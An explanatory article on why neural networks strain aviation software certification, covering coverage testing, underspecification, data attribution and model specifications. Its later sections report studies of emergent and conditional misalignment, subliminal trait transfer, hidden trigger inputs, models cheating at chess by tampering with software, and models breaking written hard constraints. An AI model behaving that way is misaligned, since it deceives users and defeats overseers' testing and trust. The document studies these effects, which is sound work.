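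Repairs also differ. After an accident like the one at Warsaw, a programmer could change one condition in the airliner's rule and see which tests the change affects. The drone's designers would add wet landings to the data and retrain the network, which could change every weight. Salay and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to reuse earlier safety assessments.

The example isn't a perfect case for machine learning, because a skilled engineer might be able to write a rule for four measurements. Banks and Ashmore themselves say that machine learning is arguably unsuitable for safety work if someone can write down the exact behaviour.

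### Where the chain breaks

Most of the documents in the conventional chain still exist for a network. The trouble is in the middle:

| Link | Hand-written airliner detector | Learned drone detector |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement to high-level requirement | Engineers write both and link them | The same |
| High-level to low-level requirement | Engineers write and review each step | Nobody can write a readable low-level requirement |
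| Low-level requirement to code | The line of code traces to its requirement | The program that runs the network traces normally, but the weights do not |
| High-level requirement to tests | Testers expect every test to pass | Testers expect some wrong answers and set a required score |
| Tests to code structure | Full coverage shows that each condition matters | Full coverage says almost nothing about the weights |
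| Source code to the program on board | Developers compile and load it | The same |

Three proposals for replacing the low-level requirement in a learned component show why the second link fails. Banks and Ashmore propose the training data. Aravantinos and Diehl add the network's architecture and the full training settings, because the data alone do not determine the weights. Dmitriev and colleagues use the trained network itself, since a programmer needs only its weights and simple arithmetic to implement it. *Runway Sign Classifier* does the same in a 2023 attempt to reach Level C.

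The third proposal best fits DO-178C's idea of a low-level requirement, but it makes that requirement a mass of numbers that no reviewer can compare with the high-level requirement. If the data are the requirement, reviewers can look through them but cannot check the step from the data to the weights by reading. Each proposal leaves a gap in traceability, though at a different step.

#### Weights that trace to nothing

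Aravantinos and Diehl point out that training changes values in memory, not the network's code, and that nearly all the behaviour depends on those values. DO-178C has rules for data files that change what a program does, but they require developers to verify all the behaviour that results from the file. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for a small configuration table but impossible for a large network.

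Aravantinos and Diehl suggest tracing the decisions engineers make as they develop a network. Engineers work by trial and error, so each version would have a link to the one before it and a score showing that it was an improvement. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could cheat by submitting only the last version and claiming to have got it right first time. A training program could instead record which examples most influenced each weight, but they reject this as useless to a reviewer, because in 2018 nobody could interpret the role of a particular neuron.

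They also propose a "domain coverage model" between the high-level requirement and the data. It would divide "urban streets", for example, into one-way streets, roundabouts and so on, and every image would trace to one of these categories. This would show if a dataset had no roundabouts. When they submitted the work to a safety conference, a reviewer objected that it still gave no confidence that the trained network would meet its requirements. The objection is fair, because the links go only as far as the data.

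#### Full coverage from one test

The smallest possible network, a single neuron, is enough to show why structural coverage fails. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with zero. It can do the airliner detector's job in two lines, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

`score = a*weight_on_wheels + b*low_airspeed + c*wheel_spin + d`

`landed = score > 0`

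With a = 2, b = 1, c = 1 and d = −2.5, this gives the same answer as the hand-written rule for all eight combinations of inputs. For example, the score on the ground at low speed with the wheels still is 2 + 1 + 0 − 2.5 = 0.5, so `landed` is true.

A single test runs both lines and achieves full statement coverage. MC/DC needed four tests for the hand-written rule, but here the only decision is whether the score is above zero, so two tests are enough, one for each answer. Standing on the runway and flying slowly with the wheels still will do. Other weights can pass the same tests:

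| a, b, c, d | What the neuron does | Two tests for full MC/DC | All four tests of the hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, −2.5 | Follows the correct rule | Passes | Passes |
| 1, 0, 0, −0.5 | Looks only at weight on the wheels | Passes | Fails |
| 1, 1, 2, −1.5 | Reports a landing whenever the wheels spin | Passes | Passes |

The neuron in the last row behaves like the hand-written line with its brackets missing, and could release the spoilers just after take-off.

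The neuron can also contain a function that nobody asked for, without the coverage measure revealing it. Suppose it has a fourth input, `maintenance_mode`, with a weight of 3, which is enough to make `landed` true in flight when the input is on. In the hand-written line, MC/DC revealed that no test had used the maintenance mode. For the neuron, the same two tests still give full coverage without using it.

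A reviewer can spot a suspicious 3 among five numbers, but not among millions. A larger network repeats the same few lines of code in a loop, so adding neurons adds numbers and hardly any code. Many networks replace negative scores with zero. Even if a programmer writes that step as a branch, a single input will usually run both sides of it, because some neurons produce positive scores and others negative ones.

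Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that for most of the networks they tested, a single randomly chosen input ran 100 per cent of the code but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons. They proposed measuring "neuron coverage", the share of neurons whose output has passed a threshold in at least one test. Their program searched for inputs that raised this share and made similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors. In one, a driving network that had correctly turned left at a bend steered into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker.

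The method is good at finding faults, but neuron coverage doesn't replace MC/DC. An engineer can ask which requirement a line of code serves if it has never run, but there is no requirement to compare with a neuron that has never been active. Searching for disagreement between networks also misses any mistake they all share, and Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests such mistakes could be common.

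### What regulators and industry concluded

By 2020 regulators had reached similar conclusions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2020), wrote in its first AI roadmap that data-driven learning "cannot be assessed through traditional approaches". The next month it published a report with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing autopilots, on a network that guides aircraft to a runway by camera. Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), which reproduces the press release, lists difficulties the two examined, including keeping a full description of what the system should do and guaranteeing that it has no unintended functions. The report introduced a development cycle for "learning assurance", meaning planned actions to show that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. EASA called the work a first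 major step.

The press release also said that the project's calculations showed it was feasible to guarantee the safety of neural networks at the appropriate levels of criticality. That claim needs caution, partly because Daedalean hoped to sell such systems and partly because the guarantees are conditional. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a reissue of the partners' second report from 2021, explain that performance guarantees depend on the network receiving the same kind of inputs in service as in development. Ladkin and Littlewood set the same condition for measuring the reliability of ordinary software. The second report therefore examined how a monitor could detect unfamiliar inputs, using a network that spots other aircraft. It also examined whether guarantees still hold when engineers move a network from the computers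 used to train it to the one on board.

Cima and colleagues warn that developers who compare many networks on the same test set and keep the best may invalidate the guarantee, because they have in effect fitted the network to the test data. DO-178 guards against a similar mistake by excluding tests that a developer wrote to match the code.

On 30 April 2021, SAE International published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns*. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, had formed a joint group of more than 500 engineers and researchers to work on it. The group compared existing aviation standards with the way people develop machine learning. SAE International describes the document's purpose as understanding how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used". Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For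 Certifying AI*, reports the document's conclusion that these standards are inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems.

The group wanted to build on the existing standards. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), a set of slides from that February, kept the standards for whole systems and for individual software and hardware items, and placed a new machine-learning standard between them. This matches the link-by-link comparison, in which the top and bottom of the chain hold and the middle breaks. The agreement between these documents is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same people worked on them. Christophe Gabreau of Airbus co-chaired the EUROCAE group and contributed to the French white paper, and Guillaume Soudain of EASA reviewed the white paper and worked on the reports with Daedalean.

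### Learned faults are still systematic

Despite these gaps, there is a good case that a neural network is not a completely new kind of hazard. A model with frozen weights is software that does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. Salay and colleagues accept that networks have new kinds of fault, such as bad training examples, but they find nothing new in how networks fail. A faulty network, like most faulty software, gives a wrong output for some input.

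Much of the existing work therefore carries over. The code that runs the network is simple arithmetic, and programmers can write it from ordinary requirements, trace it and test its timing and memory use. Dmitriev and colleagues find that DO-178C's objectives for planning, quality assurance and version control apply at any level. They conclude that a frozen network can meet every objective for Level D, where a failure would have only minor effects. The broken link doesn't prevent this because Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements.

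A frozen network that processes each image separately can be easier to assess than a conventional program in one respect, because its output depends only on the current input. It therefore meets Ladkin and Littlewood's condition about memory, which many large programs fail. Their other conditions still apply, and somebody has to know the right answer for every test image.

This argument is right about the type of failure, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence. At Levels A to C, that evidence comes partly from reading low-level requirements and tracing code to them, and neither method works for a neural network's weights.

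### Three meanings of "non-deterministic"

A frozen network normally produces the same output whenever it receives the same input, yet people often give inherent unpredictability as another reason for treating networks as different. Delseny and colleagues call learned algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", meaning that they involve chance. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) goes further and argues that DO-178C assumes the same input always produces the same output, and that a trained network does not satisfy this assumption. The second claim mixes up training, sampling and execution.

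Training usually starts with random weights and uses the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data can produce different networks. But the manufacturer installs only one of them. Aravantinos and Diehl also propose recording the random seeds (the numbers that start the computer's random choices) and the software and hardware versions, so that the record identifies one network.

Some designers choose to sample the output. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the program around it often picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Designers can make it always pick the most likely word instead. A landing detector that reports the category with the highest score does not sample.

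Results can vary slightly between runs because computers round numbers. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A processor that does many additions at once may do them in a different order each time, so a score very close to a threshold could fall on either side. Conventional programs have this problem too, and engineers can avoid it by fixing the order of the additions.

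A percentage score does not imply randomness either. A deterministic detector that is right on 98 per cent of a set of test images will get the same 2 per cent wrong on every run. The uncertainty is about which inputs it will receive in service, as it is for any program with hidden faults.

### Functions that nobody can fully specify

A deeper difficulty is that engineers often choose machine learning for tasks that are hard to specify in detail. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that if engineers could break "detect pedestrians" into low-level requirements, they could program the task by hand. Engineers use neural networks because decades of attempts to do this for computer vision gave worse results. At the higher levels, the standards therefore call for a document of low-level requirements, but engineers who could write it would have much less reason to use a network.

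Delseny and colleagues show how hard it is to define "pedestrian". A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Changing the word to "person" includes them, but the dictionary defines a person as a "human", which is no easier to recognise in an image. Any definition outside mathematics has this problem, and hand-written vision software would have it too. It matters more with machine learning because learning is most useful where a word is hardest to define in terms of pixels.

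Delseny and colleagues conclude that the dataset has to count as part of the specification, and that developers should check it for correctness and completeness as they would check written requirements. Salay and Czarnecki disagree, writing that a training set is "not an adequate substitute for a specification". A written rule such as "airspeed below 80 knots" applies to every speed, including ones that nobody has tested, whereas a dataset gives the right answer only for the examples in it. The network's behavior between those examples depends on the training.

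Salay and Czarnecki have the stronger argument if the data must serve as the whole specification, but Delseny and colleagues mainly propose using data to supplement written requirements. Salay and colleagues had already suggested writing down whatever people can specify. If pedestrians are always under nine feet tall, for example, developers can use that fact to reject some false detections, although it won't help the network find a person it has missed.

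The dilemma does not affect every network. Dmitriev and colleagues mention networks that calculate an aircraft's dynamics more efficiently than conventional methods. For these networks, the conventional calculation can serve as the specification, and engineers can compare the network's answers with it for as many inputs as they like.

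## Experiments on training data as a specification, 2020 to 2026

If training data are to replace low-level requirements, as Banks and Ashmore proposed, the data should determine how the finished model behaves, and people should be able to predict that behaviour by examining the data. Researchers have tested both expectations since 2020, first on image classifiers and medical models, and more recently mostly on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict the next word.

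### Equal scores, different behaviour

Engineers usually judge a trained model on held-out data, examples they set aside at random before training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models with equally good held-out scores. This becomes a safety problem when those models behave differently in service.

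A model with two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are readings from two sensors, and in every training example both readings equal y. Any weights that satisfy

w₁ + w₂ = 1

then give perfect answers, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Held-out examples cannot separate these models, because the sensors agree there too. If the second sensor later sticks at zero, the first model is still right, the second predicts zero every time and the third is wrong by half. The data give no reason to prefer any of them, so the choice depends on accidents such as the random starting weights.

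D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in full-sized models. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. They also trained 30 copies of a larger classifier, BiT, all from the same partly trained starting point. They compared the copies on ordinary held-out photographs, heavily corrupted versions of those photographs, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The figures in brackets are standard deviations between copies, in percentage points.

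| Test | ResNet-50, mean accuracy (spread) | BiT, mean accuracy (spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on corrupted ones, so an engineer could not have found the more robust copies by picking the highest scorers on ordinary photographs.

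To check whether small differences between copies were due to chance, D'Amour and colleagues calculated how far the scores would spread if errors fell at random among the copies. The spread on ordinary photographs was about what chance would produce. On ObjectNet, a spread as large as the one between ResNet-50 copies would occur by chance only about twice in 1,000 tries. Changes in brightness had much less effect on the spread than pixelation did, so the training data constrain some kinds of behaviour better than others.

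Underspecification also affects models much simpler than neural networks. In one of the study's examples, 1,000 linear models predicted pressure in the eye from genetic variants, many of which nearly always occur together. The models did about equally well on British people like those in the training data. On people from other backgrounds, their accuracy varied widely and correlated only weakly (0.135) with their accuracy on the British group. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease also diverged on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data, although that test had only 287 images.

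Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of bad data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Every copy trained on those pictures would tend to rely on the ink, and a careful reviewer might notice it. With underspecification, copies trained on identical data behave differently, and a reviewer cannot tell from the data which copy the manufacturer has installed. Recording the random seed, as Aravantinos and Diehl suggested, lets somebody reproduce that copy but does not explain its behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for each behaviour that matters, which somebody must first have thought of and written down.

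Later work on language models has found much larger differences between copies. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, varying only the random seed. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small dataset, which here contained about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 in which the assistant's answers matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. During training the model also received a standing instruction, known as a system prompt, to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The researchers hoped this would confine the effect of the 90 examples to role-play. When they tested the copies without the instruction, the effect was confined in nine of the ten. They then told those nine to be funny when role-playing and asked for their names. Some never answered "Hitler", while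 others did so up to 90 per cent of the time.

### Insecure code and its controls

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training on one narrow subject can change a language model's behaviour on many others, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. The resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

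Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets:

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant supplies | Broad misalignment in the 2025 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a programming task | Insecure code, with no warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching | The same insecure code | No |

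The educational control is the most informative for anyone who wants to treat data as requirements. It used the same assistant code as the harmful dataset and changed only the requests. Betley and colleagues suggested that supplying insecure code on request doesn't imply bad intentions, whereas slipping it to an unsuspecting user does. A reviewer who checked only the code, even line by line, could not have distinguished the two datasets.

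That control turned out to be weaker than it first seemed. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset, and the copies gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When the researchers added wording that resembled the training prompts, with a remark about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 per cent of the answers to the same questions were misaligned. Copies trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording, which ties the effect to the educational data. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3 per cent of its answers misaligned.

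Diluting bad data with good data can hide the problem in a similar way. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, even when its fine-tuning data was 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent harmless conversation. When Dubiński and colleagues told it to format its answers as Python code, the figure rose to 25 per cent. With the same instruction, the figure was 22.3 per cent for a model whose data contained only 20 per cent insecure code. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers to a user who was bored on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were.

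These models resemble the landing detector with a hidden `maintenance_mode`. MC/DC could expose the untested input in that hand-written line, but language models have no equivalent measure, so testers have to guess that fishing matters.

The experiments have limits. Other language models judged the answers, and Dubiński and colleagues call their own set-up small-scale and artificial. But *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic that found emergent misalignment under realistic training conditions. Standard alignment training then made the model behave safely in chat-like conversations, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent.

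Some of the cause may lie in the model's earlier training data, which a reviewer of the fine-tuning set would not see. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after such fine-tuning, and found that it had strengthened internal patterns associated with deception, manipulation and sarcasm. By amplifying single patterns, the researchers could make a well-behaved model give up to 62 per cent misaligned answers. They could also reverse the effect in a misaligned model. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of these patterns, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, the insecure code brings out a character that the model had already learned from ordinary human writing.

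If so, emergent misalignment is mainly a problem of language models. A network that sorts four measurements into "landing" or "landed" has not learned any characters that new training could bring out. Salay and colleagues had already made a weaker claim that applies to all learned components, which is that new training can change behaviour unrelated to the new examples.

### Traits hidden in number sequences

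Somebody who reads insecure code can at least see that something is wrong with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can also acquire a trait from data in which people can see nothing wrong at all, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
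2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a "student", the same original model without the instruction, on the remaining sequences.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before. The effect depends on the teacher and student being made from the same base model. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

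A short calculation shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose both models begin with weights w₀, and extra training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between the two outputs, its first step is in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and d is

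dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights or sideways, but never away from them, and this is true whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, its table J is different and the guarantee disappears. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for neural networks in general, and showed the effect in a simple classifier as well as in language models. The calculation gives only a direction, though, and the step towards the teacher may be too small to notice.

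Other work shows that the signal depends little on what the numbers mean to a reader. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that shuffling the numbers within the answers, or paraphrasing the training text, destroys the signal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes research that traced most of the transfer to a few "divergence tokens". A token is a word, part of a word or a short group of digits, and divergence tokens occur at the rare points where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens.

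More complicated behaviour can pass the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences gave French answers to 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and to none with male names. In another experiment, models played chess games that they could win only by tampering with the software. Students of a cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model and at most 7.3 per cent for students trained on numbers from non-cheating teachers. This last result shows that training on numbers does not by itself make a model cheat.

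The same researchers tested whether a student could learn a skill it had never had, predicting the outputs of a small network with random weights. The student's predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in those outputs, against 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula. The student achieved this only when it trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to many possible tokens, and its predictions explained none of the variation when it trained on the tokens the teacher chose.

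Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α sets the size of the correction, and B and A are two narrow tables of numbers. The rank r, which is the width of B, limits how complicated the correction can be. Nief and colleagues found that animal preferences passed to students best at intermediate values of r and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. The system prompt also mattered. One student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. The students in *Beyond Owls* also learned through LoRA, so their stronger results don't show whether such traits also pass to students under full fine-tuning.

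The risk is therefore narrow for most safety-critical components. A network trained from scratch on sensor recordings has no teacher model, so the risk does not arise there, but it does when a manufacturer trains a network on the outputs of a closely related network. The nine data checks that Banks and Ashmore proposed would be unlikely to catch the problem, because the data can be correct, consistent and plentiful and still carry the trait.

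### Tracing an output back to the data

If people cannot foresee a model's behaviour by reading the data, they might still use data attribution methods to trace a behaviour back to the training examples behind it. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but this requires a full retraining for every example. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining.

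For a training example z and a question q, the influence is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the error on z would change if each weight increased slightly, and ∇L(q) does the same for the question q. H, the Hessian, describes how these gradients change as the weights move. The product H⁻¹∇L(z), divided by the number of examples, estimates how far the weights would shift if z were missing. Multiplying by ∇L(q) converts that shift into a change in the error on q. A high positive score means the model would answer q worse without z.

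Suppose a model has one weight, w, chosen to minimise the total of ½(w − y)² over the values y = 2, 4 and 9. The best w is their average, 5. For the value 9, the gradient is 5 − 9 = −4, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 9 would move w by −4/3, to about 3.67, but retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3. The predicted shift is in the right direction but too small, because the method assumes that each example is a tiny share of the data. With 1,000 examples, the error in the predicted shift would be about 0.1 per cent.

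Language models are much harder. For a billion weights, H would have a billion billion entries, so every practical method uses a rough substitute. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists deeper problems. The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error, which it rarely does. The true effect of removing one example varies with the random seed, and a method that considers examples one at a time can miss the combined effect of a group.

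Sindlinger and colleagues tested three versions of the method where they knew what the answer should be. They trained small models of the GPT-2 type on a collection of text, and trained matching models on the same text without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or supported a particular fact. They kept the questions that only the fully trained model answered correctly, and checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed material. These are the best results for their largest model and for a separate one trained on Wikipedia:

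| What the answer depended on | Share of the top ten from the removed material |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "there are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, or words such as "anymore" | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, in general text | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | 26% |

An ordinary keyword search did better on one row of the table, where it found the right kind of sentence for "himself" every time. The table also makes the methods look better than they are, because the scores come from comparing a right answer with a wrong one, and an investigator may not know which is which.

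Many of the other sentences were only loosely relevant. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, two-thirds of the top ten in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two places. Removing the supporting sentences also lowered the model's score surprisingly little, from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent on facts with enough support in Wikipedia, so a fact in a language model often can't be traced to a single source.

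The project used 1,730 hours of processor time on high-end AI chips, including failed runs, although the models were tiny by current standards and the researchers searched only a sample of about 5 million sentences. They cite earlier work on larger models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

Methods for tracing what a model has learned to its training documents may quickly become more accurate, but a 2026 experiment found that accuracy fell sharply when many documents taught the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught invented facts to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, so that they knew exactly which documents each fact came from. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found about 90 per cent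 of the sources. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10 per cent. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the question cut that share to almost nothing.

They traced part of the trouble to the usual measure of error. If the model gives a token the probability p, the usual gradient is

∇L = (1 − p)∇L′

where L′ is an alternative measure called the negative log-odds. Once the model has learned a fact well, p is close to 1 for the very token that states it. At p = 0.99 the token counts for only a hundredth of its weight under L′, and less informative tokens drown it out. Yu and colleagues switched to L′ and scored each document by its few most influential tokens. That raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points, and in one test from 1 per cent to all of them. The invented facts were much tidier than real knowledge, though, and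 keyword search did well on them too.

DO-178C's links between requirements and code let an inspector find code that serves no requirement. Even a perfect attribution method could not do the same for a trained model, because attribution starts from a behaviour somebody has already noticed and ranks the training examples that contributed to it. It cannot reveal a behaviour nobody has thought to ask about, or show that anyone wanted the behaviour it traces. It is more useful to accident investigators, who have a specific wrong answer to explain.

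The formula applies to any network trained by gradients, but the accuracy figures are for language models. A small component such as the drone's landing detector is an easier case, because its designers could realistically leave out a group of examples, retrain it several times and compare the results directly.

### Published constitutions and model specifications

While researchers were finding these problems with data, AI companies returned to written requirements. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave, and Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models on 22 January 2026 (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026). Companies use such documents to train models as well as to inform the public. In one common method, a language model rates sample answers against the written principles, and training favours the higher-rated answers.

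These documents resemble high-level requirements with no low-level requirements beneath them. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* argues that engineers can still examine the text itself, even if they cannot trace a model's behaviour to it. It lists criteria from DO-178C, including that requirements should be accurate, unambiguous, consistent and verifiable.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for places where the OpenAI document fails to meet such criteria. The researchers drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered more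 than 300,000 such requests. The researchers scored how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. Most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

Three language models from different companies then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. In a random sample of the requests, all five complied on 76.1 per cent and all five failed on 1.1 per cent. Among the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed most, all five failed on 9.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five different answers all break the rules, the rules may be at fault. When they read such cases, they found principles that contradict each other.

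Any two judges agreed on about 70 per cent of answers, and many of their disagreements came from reading the same principle differently. The 9.7 per cent figure counts an answer as a failure only if a majority of judges objected to it. If one objection is enough, the figure rises to 49.4 per cent. A DO-178C test needs a correct result taken from the requirement, and here the three judges often could not agree on one.

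The requests were written to provoke conflicts, so these rates don't describe everyday use, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But the gaps in the text affect training as well as testing. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when principles conflict, the people or programs that rank sample answers must use their own discretion. Some of the model's behaviour then comes from choices the document does not record.

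*BMMS* (2026), published in November, tested whether models under pressure would break the hard constraints in the Model Spec of December 2025, which are supposed to have no exceptions. GPT-4o, released long before that version, broke them at a rate of 41.5 per cent. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, still broke them at a rate of 31.7 per cent. Two Claude models broke them less often, at 22.0 and 23.2 per cent, although Anthropic had no part in writing the document. All the models followed Anthropic's constitution more reliably, so a company's score for compliance with its own rules depends partly on how demanding those rules are.

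The Claude models presumably avoided most violations because of their general training and Anthropic's own rules, which overlap with OpenAI's. A model can therefore comply with a document that had little or no role in shaping it, so compliance alone isn't enough to trace the behaviour to the written rule.

This return to written requirements is specific to language models, because they can process a principle stated in ordinary words, whereas a landing detector can't use a written explanation of what "landed" means.

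### One question standing for many

Testers of conventional software save a great deal of work by letting one input stand for a class of inputs. If the code compares airspeed with 80 knots and does nothing else with it, a test at 60 knots also covers 50 and 70, because the code sends all three down the same path. Nobody can identify such classes by reading a neural network's weights, so testers have to find out by experiment whether the network treats similar inputs similarly.

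*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models in November 2026. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers tested 18 models and gave each several tries at every question.

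The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on every variation in a family of questions, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent, and one of the weaker models outside the top five reached only 18.6 per cent. The top five could solve every family when they had four chances, so lack of ability does not explain their drop.

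Four tries at each of four questions make 16 answers. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes fall independently, it will get all 16 right in

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

or 61 per cent of families. The actual figure of nearly 86 per cent suggests that mistakes cluster in particular families, as one would expect of systematic failures. Pictures were a common weak point, since visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than with text.

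Models probably fail at simple tasks less often than the exam suggests. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries during May and June 2026, and they preferred questions where a failure would look absurd. The results show that such failures exist and how they are distributed, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

Two causes contribute to the inconsistency. A model usually gives different answers to the same question because it samples words randomly, which a landing detector does not do. A model can also get a slightly altered question wrong because it fails to treat similar inputs alike. Any learned component can fail this way, as the driving network in *DeepXplore* did when given a darker image.

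A tester therefore cannot assume that a learned component will handle all dark images the way it handles one. Testing it on many images drawn at random from its operating conditions can still give a failure rate for those conditions, as random testing can for ordinary software that meets Ladkin and Littlewood's requirements. This requires someone to specify the conditions and keep the component within them.

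## Rules written for learned components, 2018 to 2026

Regulators that accept a neural network without written low-level requirements need some other evidence that it will behave safely. Aviation has the most detailed proposals. In a draft from spring 2021, quoted in Aviation Today (2021), EASA said that assurance should shift to the data, the learning process and checks on what the model has learned. EASA published its first guidance for developers that December. Five years later, the main rules are still drafts and cover only the less critical functions.

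### Learning assurance and the W-shaped lifecycle

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, gives EASA's full definition of learning assurance. Under this definition, errors in the learning process must be corrected so that the finished component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. The component must also generalize, which means handling inputs that were not in its training data, and be robust, which means tolerating small disturbances such as noise in an image.

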